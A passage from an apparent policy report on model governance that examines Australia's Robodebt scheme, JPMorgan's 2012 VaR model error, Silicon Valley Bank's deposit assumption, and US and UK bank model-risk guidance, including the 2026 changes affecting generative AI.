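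Good practice may also depend on a history that is hard to copy. *Seven features of safety in maternity units* describes a British unit with one of the country's lowest rates of birth complications. The unit developed its own emergency training in 2000 and kept updating it. The researchers compared it with five other units, a step early HRO research did not take. But they chose it partly because staff already rated its teamwork and safety culture highly, so its record can't show that the culture produced the results.

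### When copied practice becomes ritual

The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977) that organisations adopt formal procedures partly to look legitimate to outsiders, and then keep them separate from the real work. Ontario's near-perfect use of a checklist with no clear improvement fits this account, as do the English units that treated the catheter checklist as a form to fill in for a later audit.

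Some sceptics in the AI safety community expect the same of high-reliability practices that AI companies borrow from hospitals or aviation. They argue that a checklist helps when people already understand the task and know which steps prevent harm, and that much AI research doesn't meet those conditions. If a practice is expensive, suits the work badly and gives staff no way to rehearse failures, the sceptics expect staff to follow it only superficially and gradually come to accept deviations from it. They think, however, that letting staff report mistakes without fear of punishment would be useful almost anywhere.

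The argument is weaker for adopters than for AI developers, because nobody has a reliable list of steps for making a new kind of model safe, whereas a hospital knows how to validate a model locally and can rehearse working without it. There is still a serious risk that an adopter will complete a validation form without actually doing the checks, as can happen with a surgical checklist.

What managers measure affects whether they notice problems with a rollout. Penda's managers tracked what clinicians did after a warning, so they discovered that their first month was going badly. Ontario's hospitals reported how often they completed the checklist, which could be close to 100% even if nobody in the operating theatre had changed what they did.

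## Australia's Robodebt scheme and ignored warnings

Robodebt was an Australian scheme for recovering supposed welfare overpayments. It used a simple automated rule and no machine learning, but it is still one of the most fully documented cases of how officials treat warnings about a faulty model. A royal commission, Australia's highest form of public inquiry, heard 115 witnesses and obtained more than 958,000 government documents. Lawyers and policy staff warned before the launch that the rule conflicted with the law, but the government ran the scheme anyway from 2015 to 2019.

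Two departments shared responsibility. Social Services set welfare policy, while Human Services made the payments, through its agency Centrelink, and ran Robodebt.

### How averaging produced false debts

By law, each benefit payment depended on what the recipient actually earned in that fortnight. The tax office had only employers' totals, often for a whole year. If a total did not match what a recipient had declared, and they did not explain the difference, Robodebt spread the total evenly over the fortnights and treated the average as their income for each one.

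Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year, loses her job, and claims A$500 a fortnight for the second half, correctly declaring no income. For simplicity, assume the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100.

| Per fortnight | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights out of work |
|---|---|---|
| Actual income | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Income after averaging | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
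| Benefit she received | A$0 | A$500 |
| Benefit due on averaged income | Not claimed | A$50 |
| Apparent overpayment | A$0 | A$450 |

She owes nothing, but the software would bill her A$5,850 and could add a 10% penalty. Another woman with the same annual total might have earned A$1,000 every fortnight and hidden it while on benefits, in which case the debt would be real. The annual figure alone cannot show which woman owes money. A mismatch was a good reason to ask questions, and Human Services had long used it that way. Its staff checked about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year, contacting the recipient and, if necessary, the employer. They averaged income only in limited circumstances, often with the recipient's agreement.

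### The burden of proof

Robodebt made recipients disprove the debt. The commission's overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), says they had to document earnings from up to five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for six months. Some of their employers had gone out of business. Officials left the compliance division's phone number off the letters to push people online, where the system sometimes crashed or deleted income they had already declared. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* adds that the commission heard evidence that Centrelink refused to review debts without payslips or bank statements.

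Not replying counted against recipients, but many letters went to old addresses, and only about 40% of people made contact in the 2015 pilots. Replying could be just as risky. If the woman in the example had logged on and correctly confirmed that she earned A$26,000 that year, the software would have averaged that income without warning her. By 27 January 2017, 99,404 people had debts based on averaging, or 76% of those who had been through the online system.

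The pilots had given Human Services a good idea of how many people would not respond, but nobody properly evaluated the pilots before the full launch in September 2016. The department then began sending 20,000 letters a week, which matched the number of files its staff had previously checked in a year.

### Legal advice before the launch

*Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023) lists the internal warnings by date. In November 2014 David Mason, an acting director at Social Services, called the proposal "flawed" because the law required a fortnightly assessment. The department's in-house lawyers raised the same concern. In January 2015 another manager told Human Services that Social Services did not support the plan, because it was probably unlawful, would be inaccurate and defeated the purpose of assessing income each fortnight. Serena Wilson,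 a deputy secretary at Social Services, also raised concerns by email.

At first Human Services passed the warning on to the ministers of the two departments, Scott Morrison and Marise Payne. Its February briefing noted Social Services' view that the plan would need new legislation. On 20 February Morrison, the social services minister, agreed that the departments should work on the necessary changes. Eleven days later, a draft proposal for Cabinet stated that no legislation was required. It did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the method of assessing income would stay the same. A Cabinet committee approved it on 25 March.

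Money and haste explain much of this. The government expected the budget package to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through Robodebt. Legalising averaging would have meant retrospectively changing the basis on which people had received benefits, and Parliament and the public would probably have objected. Within Human Services, Tenille Collins worried that nobody had tested the idea with lawyers or outside groups. A director, Jason Ryman, shared her reservations but felt he had no time to act on them.

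The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, intentionally misled Social Services officers while the two departments prepared the submission. Catherine Holmes, the former judge who led the royal commission, did not think anyone closely involved could have believed that averaging had been dropped. Both findings could be true, because Withnell may have misled people who knew less about the plan, or tried to mislead people who already knew the truth.

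Human Services knew of the lawyers' objection and the main reasons for it, but the written advice stayed at Social Services. SBS reports that Human Services consulted lawyers three times in 2015 but never explicitly asked whether averaging was lawful. An official quoted by SBS thought further advice was unnecessary because the first advice should have ended the proposal.

### Staff, newspapers and the tax office

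Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer at Human Services, noticed the fault in her own cases. In early 2016 she told her supervisor and an internal help desk that staff were being asked to "ignore evidence that no debt exists". A year later she wrote to Kathryn Campbell, the head of the department, because she feared that others were misleading Campbell about how much the process had changed. Taylor and other public servants told the royal commission that managers had not taken their concerns seriously, according to The Canberra Times. Some staff felt silenced and left the public service.

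Taylor's warning about Robodebt was specific and reached the top of her department, so a better reporting form would have made little difference. At the US veterans' health service, by contrast, AI errors were hard to find because the reporting form had no category for them.

By December 2016 the press was reporting many wrong debts, and some people had first heard about theirs from debt collectors. One report was about a young man's suicide. The Australian Council of Social Service, which represents welfare organisations, wrote to the human services minister, Alan Tudge, and explained the averaging error. Ministers answered that they were recovering taxpayers' money and that the system had not changed. The Goulburn Post reports that the commission accused Tudge of using the media to discourage criticism. Tudge's former media adviser, Rachelle Miller, told the commission that fewer people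 spoke out after a critic's personal information was released, "which was the intention" (North Coast Voices reprints the passage). The commission accepted that there may have been other reasons for the drop in critical stories.

Human Services responded to complaints about the service. It paused the online system in January 2017 to make improvements, took on temporary staff to answer enquiries, and hired the consultancy PricewaterhouseCoopers to help with the clumsier parts. But it kept averaging income, and never took delivery of a critical report the consultants had prepared. In July 2017 a tax office director asked the department to "cease and desist" from using tax data until it explained how it was using them, but the department went on using the data for another two years.

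### The ombudsman's inquiry

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, began an inquiry in early 2017. Social Services obtained new advice from an in-house lawyer, who thought Human Services could rely on averaged income "as a last resort" but cited no legislation or case. Holmes found that the advice was wrong and that pressure on the lawyer had influenced it.

Officials gave the ombudsman the new advice and withheld the 2014 advice. When he pressed them, they handed it over and said that Human Services had since changed the plan to let recipients correct the figures, although the plan had included this from the beginning. Serena Wilson, who had questioned averaging in 2015, was now among those defending it. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that she intentionally misled the ombudsman.

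In April 2017 the ombudsman reported many technical problems but concluded that the scheme's rules accurately reflected the law. Human Services employees had contributed a good deal to the report. Ministers and officials then cited the report to journalists, academics and a Senate committee as proof that the scheme was legal. When the ombudsman's office raised the legal question again in 2018, Human Services persuaded it to leave the matter out of its next report. The ombudsman's review, which depended on the department for its facts, had made the scheme harder to challenge. This is close to Perrow's warning that people become less careful when they think a safeguard has worked.

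### Tribunal rulings and the court case

Recipients could also appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. Its members set aside debts several times because averaging alone could not prove what someone had earned. Human Services complied with each ruling in the individual case but kept averaging other recipients' income. It could have appealed to the tribunal's higher level if it thought the members were wrong, and its agreement with Social Services required it to refer important cases to that department. It did neither until mid-2018. The tribunal did not publish its lower-level rulings, so other recipients were unlikely to hear of them.

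The case that Human Services finally referred led Social Services to consult the law firm Clayton Utz. In August 2018 the firm advised in draft that averaging tax data to decide someone's benefit was not permissible. Social Services neither had the draft finalised nor acted on it. Anne Pulford, one of the department's lawyers, agreed when asked at the hearings that it simply left unfavourable advice in draft. This routine practice was the "no bad news" pattern that Kroll and colleagues describe.

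Two recipients, Madeleine Masterton and Deanna Amato, took the government to the Federal Court in 2019. In March, government solicitors advised Human Services that income averaging could not establish Masterton's debt. InDaily's *Department ignored legal advice on robodebt* (2022) reports that the department recalculated her debt as zero, which avoided a court ruling on the method. The department also asked for the opinion of the Solicitor-General, a senior government lawyer, who advised in September that averaged data could not prove a debt without further evidence. The government settled Amato's case, and the court declared that averaged income was insufficient proof. On 19 November, five years after the first legal advice, the government announced that it would no longer raise debts from averaged income alone.

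### Repayments and findings against officials

The government repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts totalling A$1.751 billion. The New Daily (2024) puts the 2020 class action settlement at A$1.8 billion, including repayments, and reports that several suicides have been linked to the scheme. By September 2019 the government had spent A$606 million on Robodebt to recover A$785 million, so the refunds alone made the scheme a large loss.

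According to The Conversation, the royal commission had also written that there appeared to be elements of misfeasance in public office, a deliberate abuse of official power. Lawyers for the class action later reopened the settlement, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

Discipline came slowly. In September 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials had broken the code of conduct 97 times (Wong, 2024, *Calls for ‘blinkered’ robodebt officials to face music*). Campbell committed 12 of the breaches, which included failing to seek legal advice and failing to respond adequately to whistleblowers. Some officials were fined or demoted, but nobody was dismissed.

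The anti-corruption commission at first declined to investigate the six people Holmes had referred to it, then reversed its decision. In March 2026 it found serious corrupt conduct by Withnell and Wilson and cleared the other four, including Campbell and Morrison. It did not refer anyone for prosecution, because key admissions made during the investigation are inadmissible in criminal proceedings.

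### The defence

Officials and ministers argued that averaging income was an old practice, that they used it only when recipients failed to provide better information, and that the ombudsman had approved it. The first claim is true, but staff had previously averaged income after looking at a case, whereas Robodebt did it by default. The second is hard to reconcile with the fact that 76% of people ended up with averaged debts. The third would be a good defence for someone who did not know that officials had withheld information from the ombudsman.

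Morrison's case is harder to judge. Holmes rejected as untrue his evidence that officials had told him averaging was an established way of working, and found that he knew of the advice about legislation. Morrison (2026) argued in *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct* that the 2026 findings cleared him of misleading Cabinet and supported his evidence about averaging. The anti-corruption commission accepted that he had relied on misleading departmental advice. But it was deciding whether he was corrupt, and an honest minister can still fail to ask why a legal problem disappeared in eleven days. Holmes similarly thought that Christian Porter, a later social services minister, should at least have asked to see the legal advice.

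### Culture, incentives and law

Holmes partly blamed culture, which she wrote "is set from the top down" (Attorney-General’s Department, *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report*, 2023). She also found the departments' in-house legal teams "compromised", according to Neilson's *‘Compromised’ in-house lawyers condemned in robodebt report* (2023).

Culture alone can't easily explain why Social Services changed its behaviour. In 2014 its staff objected promptly and in writing, when the scheme was another department's idea and objecting carried little risk for them. By 2017 admitting the problem would have meant refunds, lost savings and embarrassed ministers, and the department hid its own advice. Wilson was involved both times. The scheme also offered political rewards, as Morrison had promised to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat". In Amsterdam, by contrast, after a national scandal,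 an alderman expected political damage from keeping a biased model.

Not everyone followed the incentives. Mark Gladman, a senior lawyer at Human Services, told the commission he had raised concerns in 2017 (InDaily's *Govt robodebt legal advice ‘lame, unconvincing’* (2023)), and Taylor persisted for more than a year. A department with better habits might have had more people like them in senior posts. Most plausibly, the promised savings explain why the scheme began and why leaders defended it, while a culture of pleasing ministers explains why so few of them resisted. The law was clear enough throughout, but it had little effect until a case reached a court whose ruling officials could not ignore. A single scheme can't show how much each factor mattered, and the commission did not compare Robodebt with savings schemes that officials stopped in time.

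### Changes to the rules

Only two of the 57 recommendations by the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) deal directly with automated decisions. The Commission asked the government to consider a consistent legal framework for automation, under which agencies would explain their systems in plain language, publish the underlying rules and algorithms for experts to examine, and give people a clear way to seek review. It also proposed a body to monitor and audit such systems. Many of the other recommendations address the points at which officials had stopped warnings.

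| What happened to the warning | Recommended change |
|---|---|
| Cabinet did not see the legal advice | Attach advice on the need for legislation to budget proposals |
| Advice stayed in draft | Finalise it within three months or record why not |
| Staff complaints had no effect | Set up processes for managers to review and respond to feedback |
| Tribunal rulings went unpublished | Publish first-level rulings that raise important points |
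| Officials misled the ombudsman | Create a legal duty to help with investigations |

The anti-corruption commission reported in 2026 that the government had implemented the recommendations on budget proposals and on dealing with the ombudsman. The commission made no recommendations of its own. *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption*, a Monash Lens article, argues that fixing the system will take much more. The changes may not be enough, partly because officials had ignored existing rules, such as the one on referring tribunal cases. Publishing rulings is a stronger remedy because it lets outsiders see when a department ignores one.

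The government began consulting on a general framework for automated decisions in late 2024. Changes to the Privacy Act that take effect on 10 December 2026 also require organisations to disclose in their privacy policies when they use personal information in automated decisions that could significantly affect people. Disclosure would help someone who suspects a mistake, but critics had publicly explained Robodebt's error by the end of 2016 and the scheme ran for almost three more years. A right of review also relies on recipients to start a challenge, and in the pilots most people never answered the first letter. A rule requiring the department to have evidence of their fortnightly income before demanding money would have protected them better.

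## Banks and the independent checking of models

Lawyers and compliance staff could see what was wrong with Robodebt's averaging but had no power to stop it. Since 2011, American regulators have urged banks to have independent experts check important models and to give those experts the power to force changes. This practice, known as model risk management, is the most developed formal system by which adopters check the models they use. Banks have still got round it. At JPMorgan Chase in 2012, a faulty new model halved the reported risk of a portfolio that later lost at least $6.2 billion.

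### How a bank checks a model

Before the financial crisis of 2008, banks relied on models that underestimated how badly investments could fail together. Kroll and colleagues treat the crisis as a case of poor risk perception, in which new financial products gave people a reason and a means to hide risk. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance known as SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, has replaced it but describes the same basic steps.

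Suppose a bank buys a model that predicts which applicants will fail to repay a loan. The bank first adds the model to an inventory of all the models it uses or is developing. It then ranks the model by materiality, which depends on how much business the model affects and what the bank uses it for. A model that decides on billions of dollars of mortgages needs a more rigorous check than one that forecasts queues at branches. The bank should also assess its models together, because models that share a wrong assumption can all fail at once.

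Validation comes next, normally before anyone relies on the model. Validators examine its design, assumptions and data, and test whether it performs as intended. Once the model is in use, the bank compares its predictions with what happened. If the model gave 1,000 borrowers a 2% chance of default each, about 20 should default. If 60 do, the bank may have to adjust or rebuild the model. The comparison leaves out applicants the bank turned down, because the bank never learns whether they would have repaid. The bank keeps monitoring the model because customers, products and markets change.

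All these steps depend on effective challenge, which is critical review by people with the expertise, independence and standing to force changes. SR 11-7 describes these requirements as competence, incentives and influence, and a validator needs all three. An expert whose bonus depends on the lending department has a reason to approve its model, and even good findings from an independent expert change nothing if managers can ignore them.

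The same principles apply to a vendor's model, even if the vendor keeps its code and data secret. The bank should find out how the vendor designed the model, what data it used and how well the model performed, then keep testing the model against the bank's own results. It can hire outsiders to do the validation. If it customises the model, it should document and justify the changes. Ontario applied a weaker standard when it bought AI scribes, since it often accepted vendors' own statements.

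### JPMorgan's new risk model

JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office invested the bank's spare deposits. Its London traders also dealt in credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on how likely companies are to repay their debts. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013) reports that the face value of these contracts grew from $51 billion to $157 billion in the first three months of 2012. The press called the trader behind the positions the London Whale because they were so large.

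One of the bank's limits used value at risk (VaR), an estimate of the loss that a portfolio should exceed only rarely, such as one trading day in twenty. In January the portfolio pushed the investment office and the whole bank over their VaR limits. The breach lasted four days, and the bank reported it to its most senior managers, including the chief executive, Jamie Dimon. The investment office's analysts had concluded that the existing model overstated risk. On 30 January, according to the case study *JPMorgan Chase London Whale C*, the office switched to a new model, which immediately appeared to halve VaR. The breach ended, and the traders could take on much more risk.

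The analyst who wrote the new model worked for the traders, had never built a value-at-risk (VaR) model and said he felt rushed and under a lot of pressure. None of this broke the bank's rules, according to Insider Monkey's *JPMorgan Chase & Co. (JPM)*, a summary of the Senate findings. The model had untested parts, and someone had to load key trading data by hand every day.

It also contained a simple formula error. To measure volatility, the model should have divided each price change by the average of the old and new prices, but it divided by their sum, according to Forensic Legibility, a website of case studies that cites the bank's own task force. Suppose the cost of insuring a company's debt moves from 100 to 110, then to 99, then to 108.

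| Movement | Change | Divided by the average (intended) | Divided by the sum (actual) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 to 110 | +10 | 10 ÷ 105 = 9.5% | 10 ÷ 210 = 4.8% |
| 110 to 99 | −11 | −11 ÷ 104.5 = −10.5% | −11 ÷ 209 = −5.3% |
| 99 to 108 | +9 | 9 ÷ 103.5 = 8.7% | 9 ÷ 207 = 4.3% |

The sum of two numbers is always twice their average, so dividing by the sum halved every movement, and more data would not have corrected the error. The error may not explain the whole fall in VaR, because the analysts had wanted a model that produced lower risk estimates than the old one. Expecting a lower figure probably also made the error harder to notice, whereas a sudden doubling would have sent people looking for a mistake.

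The new model also changed the meaning of the limit. Suppose the limit is $100 million and the old model puts the portfolio's VaR at $120 million. If the new model puts it at $60 million, the traders can expand the same positions by two-thirds before they reach the limit. By the old measure, VaR would then be $200 million. The bank would in effect have doubled its risk appetite without any director deciding to. A bank should therefore reconsider the limit when it changes a risk model, or keep applying the limit to the old model's figure until someone independent has explained the difference.

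Checking one row of the calculation by hand would have exposed the error. In principle, comparing the model's estimates with actual losses would have exposed it too. If daily gains and losses follow a bell curve and the model estimates their volatility at half its true level, losses will exceed the VaR on about one day in five instead of the intended one in twenty. Over a quarter with 60 trading days, that is about 12 days instead of three.

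The recorded losses were also unreliable. From late January, the traders valued their contracts at more favourable prices within the market range, instead of near its midpoint as they had before. By 16 March they had reported losses of $161 million for the year, but using midpoint prices they would have reported $593 million. Checking a model against outcomes works only if the people who benefit from the model don't also decide how the outcomes are recorded.

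### Warnings that nobody had to obey

The traders exceeded the limits or warning levels on all five risk measures, including VaR. Between January and April the investment office recorded more than 330 breaches. By mid-April one measure of sensitivity to credit markets was more than 1,000% over its limit. Managers, risk staff and traders routinely received reports of the breaches, but mostly ignored the breaches or raised the limit. In February another model showed that the portfolio could lose $6.3 billion in a year. Staff in the investment office dismissed the figure as "garbage". The figure was close to the final loss partly by luck, but it warranted an investigation.

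The bank had many staff whose job was to raise objections. A risk committee approved the new VaR model, according to the magazine CFO, which summarised the bank's task force report. But some of the investment office's risk managers did not feel independent enough to challenge the office's practices, and its new chief risk officer was still learning the job while the traders built up their positions. Michael Cavanagh, who led the task force, said the model's approval and implementation had been "poorly done" (IBTimes UK's *JP Morgan Earnings*).

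The regulator's oversight also failed, although SR 11-7 had been in force for nine months and the OCC was one of the two agencies that had written it. In January JPMorgan sent the OCC routine notices that a new model would sharply lower the portfolio's reported risk, but did not obtain the OCC's approval as it should have. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found that the OCC did not ask why the bank was changing the model or how risk could fall by half overnight. JPMorgan had also withheld information about the portfolio, but the OCC received reports of the limit breaches as they happened and did not react to those either.

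The most effective challenge to the traders' prices came from outside the bank. The firms on the other side of the trades noticed that the investment office's valuations were too favourable and demanded more collateral, and the disputes reached $690 million. In May the bank's deputy chief risk officer ordered the office to use the same method as JPMorgan's investment bank, which took its prices from an independent service. By contrast, an internal review that month accepted the office's valuations as consistent with industry practice, even though midpoint prices would have added about $500 million to the losses. The outside firms had their own money at stake, and the bank could not simply overrule them.

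On 23 March Ina Drew, the head of the investment office, told the traders to stop trading, so someone had the authority to intervene, but by then the portfolio was too big to sell without heavy losses. On 10 May the bank withdrew the new model and went back to the old one.

Dimon called the affair "an exception", and a single scandal cannot show how often banks distort their models. But JPMorgan had a reputation for excellent risk management, and for months none of its limits, its committee or regulators' guidance made a trader reduce a position. Standing therefore has to include an automatic consequence, such as a halt on new trades after a breach of a limit until an independent person lifts the restriction.

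### Silicon Valley Bank's deposit assumption

The formula in Silicon Valley Bank's model may have been fine, but after the bank's stress test showed that rising interest rates would hurt its bonds, managers changed an assumption about how long customers would keep their deposits there.

Deposits that stay in a bank at low interest become more valuable to it as rates rise, because borrowing elsewhere would cost more. Suppose a bank owns $100 of bonds, owes $90 in deposits and has $10 of its own capital. Each percentage-point rise in interest rates cuts the value of its bonds by about 5%. If rates rise by two points, the bank's estimated loss depends on whether the deposits are expected to stay at low interest.

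| If rates rise by two points | Deposits behave like two-year borrowing | Deposits behave like five-year borrowing |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on bonds | $10.00 | $10.00 |
| Offsetting gain on deposits | $3.60 | $9.00 |
| Net loss | $6.40 | $1.00 |
| Capital left | $3.60 | $9.00 |

The bonds and the customers are the same in both columns, but the first bank looks close to ruin and the second looks safe.

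Assuming that deposits will stay longer can be right, since many people leave money in the same account for years. Silicon Valley Bank could also cite a consultant's study of its deposits. But its customers were mostly technology companies with balances far above the insured limit, so they had good reason to leave quickly if they became worried. In its 2023 review of its supervision of the bank, the Federal Reserve called the change in assumptions poorly supported and said it had removed no risk from the balance sheet. In March 2023 the bank announced a $1.8 billion loss on bond sales. Customers withdrew $42 billion in one day, and regulators closed the bank.

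A validator with enough authority could have asked for evidence from a period of rising rates, and kept showing the directors the old result until managers produced that evidence. Examiners did not formally criticise the bank's management of interest rate risk until November 2022, four months before it failed. By then the bonds it held had lost value, and correcting the model could do little for the bank.

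Both banks doubted their models most when the models showed too much risk. Those doubts may have been sincere, and models do sometimes overstate risk. But a bank that investigates only unwelcome results will gradually end up with models that make it look safe, even if each change seems reasonable. A change that lowers reported risk therefore needs at least as much evidence as one that raises it, and the people who gain from the lower figure should not judge that evidence.

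### What changed in April 2026

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2. They expect the new guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though it may also be relevant to a smaller bank with many complex models. The guidance sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticise a bank solely for not following it. Regulators can still act if poor management of models leads to a violation of law or an "unsafe or unsound" practice.

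SR 26-2 keeps effective challenge, but two passages raise concerns given what happened at JPMorgan. The first allows a bank to use a model before validation is complete if the business need is urgent. The bank should then tell those affected about the model's limitations and add controls, such as restricting its use or monitoring it more closely. This is reasonable when, for example, markets change overnight and the old model no longer works. But JPMorgan's traders would surely have called their need urgent, because they were over their limit. The exception is safer if someone outside the business unit decides what counts as urgent and sets an expiry date for the permission.

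The second states that the quality of validation depends on how rigorous the review is, not on how the bank organises its risk staff. That may spare banks some pointless reorganisation, and a separate department can produce weak reviews. But at JPMorgan the reporting lines were part of the problem, because the modeller worked for the traders and some risk managers felt unable to challenge them.

The definition of a model also excludes simple arithmetic of the kind found in spreadsheets, and fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. Robodebt's averaging rule would probably be excluded, but JPMorgan's VaR model would still count because it used statistics, even though its worst known error was arithmetical.

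The regulators excluded generative AI and AI agents from the guidance because such models are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance still covers other machine-learning models, such as one that scores loan applicants. Banks are supposed to use their general risk management to determine the controls for whatever the guidance leaves out.

### The case for lighter guidance and the case against

The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the change, attributes it to 15 years of supervisory experience, industry feedback and advances in modelling. The regulators wanted banks to match their checks to the size of the risk, since a practice that suits one bank may be useless at another. The OCC had already told small banks that they did not have to validate every model annually. There is a good safety argument for matching checks to risk, because a validator who spends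 the year documenting trivial models has less time for the one that could cause the bank to fail.

There is also a practical reason for leaving out generative AI. A credit model turns an applicant's details into one number, which the bank can later compare with whether the applicant repaid. A chatbot may answer the same question differently twice, staff can use it for many purposes, and its vendor may update it without the bank's involvement. The American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* accepts that applying SR 11-7 rigidly to such systems was slowing thoughtful deployment. The American Bankers Association welcomed the new guidance as making room for responsible innovation.

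The article criticises regulators for removing the old framework without replacing it. Examiners will still ask how a bank tests and challenges its generative AI, but the bank now has to work out its own answer. Many banks have an AI committee, a list of approved tools and a ban on the rest, and the article argues that these can create a false sense of security if nobody checks what staff use. It also warns that when one AI agent's output becomes another's input, an error can spread through a whole process. A second opinion piece, American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, also argues that banks still have to deal with these risks themselves.

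The first article also suggests that SR 26-2 could bind banks more than it appears to, because the Government Accountability Office had found SR 11-7 to be a "rule" in law despite its label. This is doubtful, because the finding concerned a law that requires agencies to submit their rules to Congress, and the new guidance says that departing from it will not by itself bring criticism. The more likely danger is that a bank's validators will find it harder to persuade managers to delay a popular model. They could once warn that examiners would object, but they can now give that warning only if the problem is serious enough to be unsafe or unlawful.

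Even that warning may carry less weight than before. In August the OCC finalised a rule on unsafe practices and on "matters requiring attention", its formal criticisms of banks. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee asked regulators to scrap recent policies that made such criticism harder to issue, because they could obstruct oversight of AI-enabled risks. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reports that state attorneys general also want Congress to take the opposite approach to the federal agencies. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's top regulator, has argued that banks should decide for themselves how best to use new technology (Campbell, 2026, *Fed's Bowman*).

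The failures at the two banks give some support to both sides. JPMorgan and Silicon Valley Bank both misused models while the stricter guidance was in force, so restoring it would not be enough. But if critics inside a bank had too little power when examiners could cite SR 11-7, they probably don't have more now.

The regulators promised in April to ask the public "in the near future" about banks' use of AI, including generative AI and agents. In July, a consultancy's summary, CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), still described the request as planned. The OCC's *2026 Bulletins* (2026), which runs to 2 December, contains no title matching the request, although the agencies could publish it in another form. The list does include proposed guidance on managing the risks of vendors and other third parties. The OCC published that proposal in September and extended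 its comment period in November.

### The examiners' framework

In November the OCC addressed part of the gap by giving its examiners a framework for reviewing "super intelligence", the term it now uses for AI after an executive order. The framework applies mainly to generative AI and agents. It suggests that controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of failure grow. For instance, a simple program that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents (OCC, 2026). Ranking systems by the consequences of failure is better than ranking them by technical complexity, and VA's health service could have ranked its chat tools this way.

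The framework is much less demanding than a rule, though. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists steps a bank "may" take, such as recording what a system is for, which data it can reach and when it may need human review or suspension. Some principles of model risk management may be useful, but a bank can adapt how often it tests a system and how independent the testers are. A bank also does not need a separate risk appetite for AI. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that banks are not expected to assess themselves against the document. Many probably will anyway, because it shows what an examiner may ask.

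Banks can reasonably vary how often they review systems that change every few weeks, but varying how independent the reviewers are is harder to defend. Generative AI makes expertise scarcer, so the person who understands a system best is often the one who built it or argued for buying it. That person should explain the system to the reviewers, but someone else needs to decide whether it passes.

### The British alternative

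The Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority issued supervisory statement SS1/23 in 2023, and it came into force in May 2024. It covers banks permitted to use their own models to calculate how much capital they need. Its five principles concern identifying and ranking models, governance, development and use, independent validation, and limiting the damage when a model performs poorly.

| | US guidance (SR 26-2) | UK statement (SS1/23) |
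|---|---|---|
| Main audience | Banks with more than $30 billion in assets | Banks with approved internal capital models |
| Output that counts | Quantitative estimates | Quantitative or qualitative output |
| Fixed rules and algorithms | Excluded if no statistical, economic or financial theory underlies them | Banks should consider similar checks if the rules are complex and important |
| Generative AI | Excluded | No specific exclusion |
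| Responsibility | Clear roles, which each bank assigns | A named senior manager |

The regulator expects banks to assess themselves against SS1/23 and fix any shortcomings, although SS1/23 is not a statute either. Naming a senior manager makes it harder for everyone to assume that someone else is responsible, but it does not guarantee effective challenge, because the manager may also want the model to go live. The broader definition helps with systems that produce text, but a validator cannot work out from a principle written for credit models how many invented facts are acceptable in a summary of a customer's complaint.

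There is no good comparison of how many model failures each approach prevents. The British approach seems better suited to generative AI in one respect, because a bank that starts by asking which existing checks apply to a new system is more likely to notice missing checks than a bank that starts with an exemption.

### How banks check generative AI in practice

Supervisors' questions to banks in 2026 are much better documented than the banks' answers. By June American regulators were asking about AI in routine examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). In October *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reported that three top US regulators were asking banks whether they used Chinese models and whether they could control increasingly autonomous systems. The Bank of England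 and the European Central Bank were pressing banks to improve their plans for recovering from an AI-related disruption. These accounts rely on unnamed sources, but they suggest that supervisors are interested in generative AI even where their written guidance leaves it out.

Smaller banks also face questions about their use of AI. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, and in September their umbrella group published questions, document requests and risk tiers that examiners may use (Pape (2026), in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). Questions from an examiner may do more to prompt a bank below the $30 billion threshold to make its first inventory of AI tools than federal guidance written mainly for larger banks.

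In November 2024, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority published a survey of banks, insurers and other financial firms. Three-quarters of the firms were already using AI. Only 34% said they completely understood the AI they used, while 46% said they understood it partly, largely because it came from third parties. The survey concerned AI in general and is now two years old, so it cannot show how well banks validate current chatbots. But a firm that only partly understands a vendor's model will struggle to challenge it effectively, whichever country's guidance it follows.

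Firms also seem to be planning to deploy agents faster than they are developing controls for them. The first *American Banker* article cites a 2026 Deloitte report in which nearly three-quarters of companies planned to deploy autonomous agents within two years, but only 21% had a mature way of governing them. The figures are not specific to banks, and they rely on companies' own judgement of what counts as mature, which may be generous. Banks at least have people trained to validate models, but SR 26-2 does not require banks to give them a say before an agent goes live, so each bank decides whether to do so.

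## Companies that give AI agents access to live systems

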